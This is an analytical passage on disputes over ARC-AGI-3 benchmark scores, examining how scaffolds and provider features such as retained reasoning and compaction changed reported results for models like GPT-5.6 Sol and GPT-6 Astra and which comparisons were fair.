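ARC Prize's other conclusion from the test is sound. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with the scaffold, so its zero on the same game without the scaffold can't be due to an inability to read the grid or answer in the right format.

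Better evidence for the rule comes from a competition on hidden games. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs, which won the first milestone prize, found that hand-crafted tools hurt its model and that letting it improvise worked better. The third-placed entrant had his best run with all the extra parts of his scaffold switched off, and he said that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones. These are builders' impressions of small open models, not controlled comparisons, but they concern games the builders could not see.

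### A claim of 36% on the first day

On launch day, the company Symbolica published *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In its scaffold, a coordinating agent leaves all play to other agents, which explore the game and return short summaries so that the coordinator's context window doesn't fill up. Symbolica reported that the scaffold with Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on the 25 public games and finished seven of them, at a cost of $1,005. It compares this with 0.25% for Opus 4.6 alone, which matches the model's official score at launch. ARC Prize measures official scores on the semi-private games, so the two scores seem to come from different games as well as different scaffolds, though different games could hardly explain so large a gap.

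In the Hacker News thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv relayed the builders' claim that the scaffold was not specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts.

Symbolica's scores for each game help to separate two versions of this charge. Its scaffold had already solved the same three early games that the Duke team used. If the builders had fitted it to those games, it should have done better on them than on the rest:

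| Games | Average score |
|---|---|
| ft09 (77.6%), vc33 (17.1%) and ls20 (7.1%) | 34.0% |
| The other 22 public games | 36.4% |

There is no sign of such an advantage, although three games are too few to rule out a small one. The scaffold also scored 69.2% on TR87 and 0.2% on BP35, much like the Duke scaffold. The contrast ARC Prize found between these games therefore probably comes from the games themselves.

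Chollet's charge is about the domain, so it can't be settled by scores on 25 games of the same type. The two sides may also have been talking about different things. Symbolica sells the underlying framework for any long task, but even if the framework is general, the prompts added to it could be useful only for these games.

General scaffolds have had mixed results. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general agent with memory and code tools, and it scored 5.2% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.7. Continual Harness, the scaffold that scored 20.54%, came from work on Pokémon games. Its builders made three changes for ARC-AGI-3, including a rating of how well each remembered rule had been confirmed. None of the changes contains a strategy for a particular game. The two scaffolds were run with different models, so the scores don't show which scaffold is better.

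### Two settings in OpenAI's interface

At the end of July, OpenAI joined the dispute with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished a Pokémon game, scored only 7.8% on the official leaderboard. They read records of its attempts and found that each turn went like this:

1. The scaffold sent the model the current grid with a record of earlier moves and short notes.
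2. The model reasoned privately, then replied with an action.
3. The scaffold carried out the action and discarded the private reasoning.
4. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold dropped the oldest messages.

On every turn the model had to work out the game again from its notes, without the plans and guesses behind its earlier moves. The record could also hold only recent moves. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the window holds about 42 grids. Symbolica's agents took between 118 and 516 actions in their four highest-scoring games, so a model that took as many would lose its first observations long before the end.

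OpenAI changed steps 3 and 4. With retained reasoning, the model's private reasoning stays in the conversation, so the model can continue a plan on the next turn. The developer only has to pass along the identifier of the previous response. With compaction, a summary replaces the older part of the conversation when the conversation grows too long, so what the model learned on the first level can still be available on the last.

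On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also wrote about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer interpreted the game from scratch before each action. OpenAI doesn't report a score for each setting alone, so the contribution of each is unknown.

OpenAI considers these ordinary settings because it trains its models to work with them and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. Any API customer can switch them on, and neither contains anything about games. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, and its engineers chose the settings after studying failures on the benchmark, which is how people usually tune a scaffold. But they chose from features that already existed for other purposes, so they had much less room to fit the settings to these games.

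The higher score also led to a false comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Sol's 38.3% beat the record of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But that record, 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), was an official score, while Sol's was OpenAI's own result on the public games. The choice of games matters, because with the official scaffold Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The original paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder, and these two scores fit the paper better.

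### Chollet's line

ARC Prize first answered that it tests all models without provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. Chollet moved closer to OpenAI's position by accepting general-purpose settings that every customer of the interface can use, as long as the provider didn't develop them for this benchmark. He still ruled out scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about the benchmark format". He said that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but he found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

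The official scaffold may already have treated the models unequally. According to The Decoder, it was unclear whether ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, Opus 5 and Sol had the same prompt but different memory, and part of the 22-point gap between them came from the difference in interfaces.

Chollet's line clearly excludes ARC Prize's demonstration scaffold, which replays human moves, and clearly allows compaction. A general agent such as OpenClaw is harder to classify. Its makers didn't design it for ARC-AGI-3, and others can use it, yet its score appears only on the community leaderboard. ARC Prize had to adapt it to play the games, but someone also has to connect OpenAI's settings to the games.

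ARC Prize tests commercial interfaces only if they earn more than $10 million a month, because it expects a company with that many paying customers to be under pressure to build things that work generally. This is one reason to treat the companies' own features differently, and it is a reasonable safeguard against features designed for one benchmark. But the rule also makes it easier for a large company than for an independent researcher to get a memory system onto the official leaderboard.

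### Astra under two conditions

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it under two conditions and labelled them separately. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness is the same minimal scaffold for every company's models, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the context management that the model's developer designed, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. These are the scores on the semi-private games, with costs rounded to the nearest $100:

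| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The adapter raised scores by 36 to 80 points, depending on the reasoning effort, and every run with it cost less than any run without it. With reasoning set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

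The 96.7% result also suggests that retained reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain. If this setting really switches off private reasoning, there was none to retain, and most of the 61-point gain on that row must come from compaction or another difference in how the adapter keeps the conversation.

In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning, possibly because the harness keeps the model's visible replies but discards its private reasoning. With no private reasoning, the model has to think in its replies, whereas with low reasoning some of its thinking is discarded. ARC Prize didn't test this explanation, and each figure comes from a single run.

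The 99.9% in the headlines is the best of the six adapter runs. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the draft announcement that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the score at maximum effort, and the published version gave 99.99%. The choice of run made little difference, because the gap of 1.3 points is smaller than the share of the score that one of the 55 games contributes.

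### Why 99.9% against 7.8% was a false comparison

Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage had printed the two figures side by side without saying so. Putting them in a crossed design shows what is missing:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Nearest figure: OpenAI's own 38.3%, on the public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

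Of the 92.1 points between 7.8 and 99.9, 54.9 separate the two models in the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 come from moving Astra to the adapter. The comparison therefore includes those 37.2 points in the new model's lead, though its predecessor might also have gained some of them from the adapter.

Astra would very probably still have a large lead if both models used the adapter. On the public games, OpenAI's settings added 25 points to Sol's score, nearly tripling it. A similar gain on the semi-private games would put Sol between 22% and 33%. This estimate is rough, but OpenAI's claim of a big improvement still holds after the correction.

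Even the comparison of 62.7% with 7.8% may not be perfectly fair, because the budgets could differ. ARC Prize's testing policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run. After Opus 4.8 exceeded it, ARC Prize announced a strict spending limit for each game. All 12 of Astra's runs cost more than $17,000. If Sol's run had to stay within the limit, the gap may reflect Astra's larger budget as well as its greater ability.

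### Judging the three scaffolds

The six questions for a tuned scaffold give different answers for the Duke scaffold, Symbolica's scaffold and OpenAI's adapter:

| Question | Duke | Symbolica | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had the builder seen? | Three public games | The same three, and the rest from launch day | Records of failed games, but the settings already existed |
| What does it contain? | A tool for searching past moves | A division of labour between agents and, according to Chollet, knowledge of the benchmark | Memory, with no knowledge of the games |
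| Does the gain reach unseen tasks? | On some games | On the other public games, as far as anyone can tell | Yes, on the semi-private games |
| Would users have it? | Probably not | The framework, but hardly these prompts | Yes |
| Did the compared models get equal treatment? | Yes, one model with and without it | No, the scores seem to come from different games | Not in the comparison with Sol |
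| Does the claim name the scaffold? | Yes | Yes | ARC Prize's does, but the opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* doesn't |

None of the three looks badly overfitted if the claim is only about games of this type. The Duke and Symbolica scaffolds both did well on some games that their builders had not used in development. But neither team showed that its scaffold helps with anything except these games, so their results don't support a claim about general problem-solving. ARC Prize was right to keep both off a leaderboard meant to measure general intelligence, although the Duke test is weaker evidence for that decision than ARC Prize suggests.

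Some later claims deserve more suspicion. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares an agent framework's unverified score with Opus 5 on the public games to the model's verified 30.16%. It presents the framework as the one developers use every day, but the set-up used for the games builds on PRO-LONG, which came from researchers working on this benchmark. In Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15% on a first run through the public games. On three later runs that reused manuals from earlier attempts at the same games, it scored 100% twice and 94.81% once. With Sol's manuals, the smaller Gemini-3.7-Flash reached 96.42% in the better of two runs. A tool that learns a job once and lets cheaper models repeat it could be useful to a company, but scores from runs that reuse manuals don't measure how well a model handles an unfamiliar game.

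### Does the adapter's score describe the model?

OpenAI has a strong case that the adapter's score is a better measure of Astra. The adapter keeps the model's own reasoning, which OpenAI trained its models to continue from. Human testers remember their earlier thinking, so comparing them with a model whose reasoning is erased after each move is unfair. Hardly any customers would use the model with its reasoning erased like this.

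ARC Prize has good reasons to keep the Standard score as well. Outside testers can't read the reasoning retained from one turn to the next. They also can't check how a company's compaction service decides what to keep, or compare it properly with a rival's. In the Standard harness, all the notes are visible, and the model has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should be able to do this, and Astra's score of 62.7% shows that a model can do fairly well this way.

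Both scores describe the model, but under different conditions. The Standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions, provided the connection to each model is equally good. The adapter's score is closer to the most that Astra can do, and to what a customer of OpenAI's interface would get. It supports the claim that Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, can solve almost any new game of this type, usually in fewer actions than people need. It doesn't support a claim about general intelligence, which ARC Prize says it isn't making, because the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most real-world problems.

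The tester's choice of condition now also determines whether the benchmark can still rank the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. In November it adds 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The list has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, so readers have to look up the condition behind each figure before comparing it with Astra's 62.7% or 99.9%. Scores this close to 100% are almost no help in judging which of these models is better, whereas Astra still had 37 points to gain in the Standard harness.
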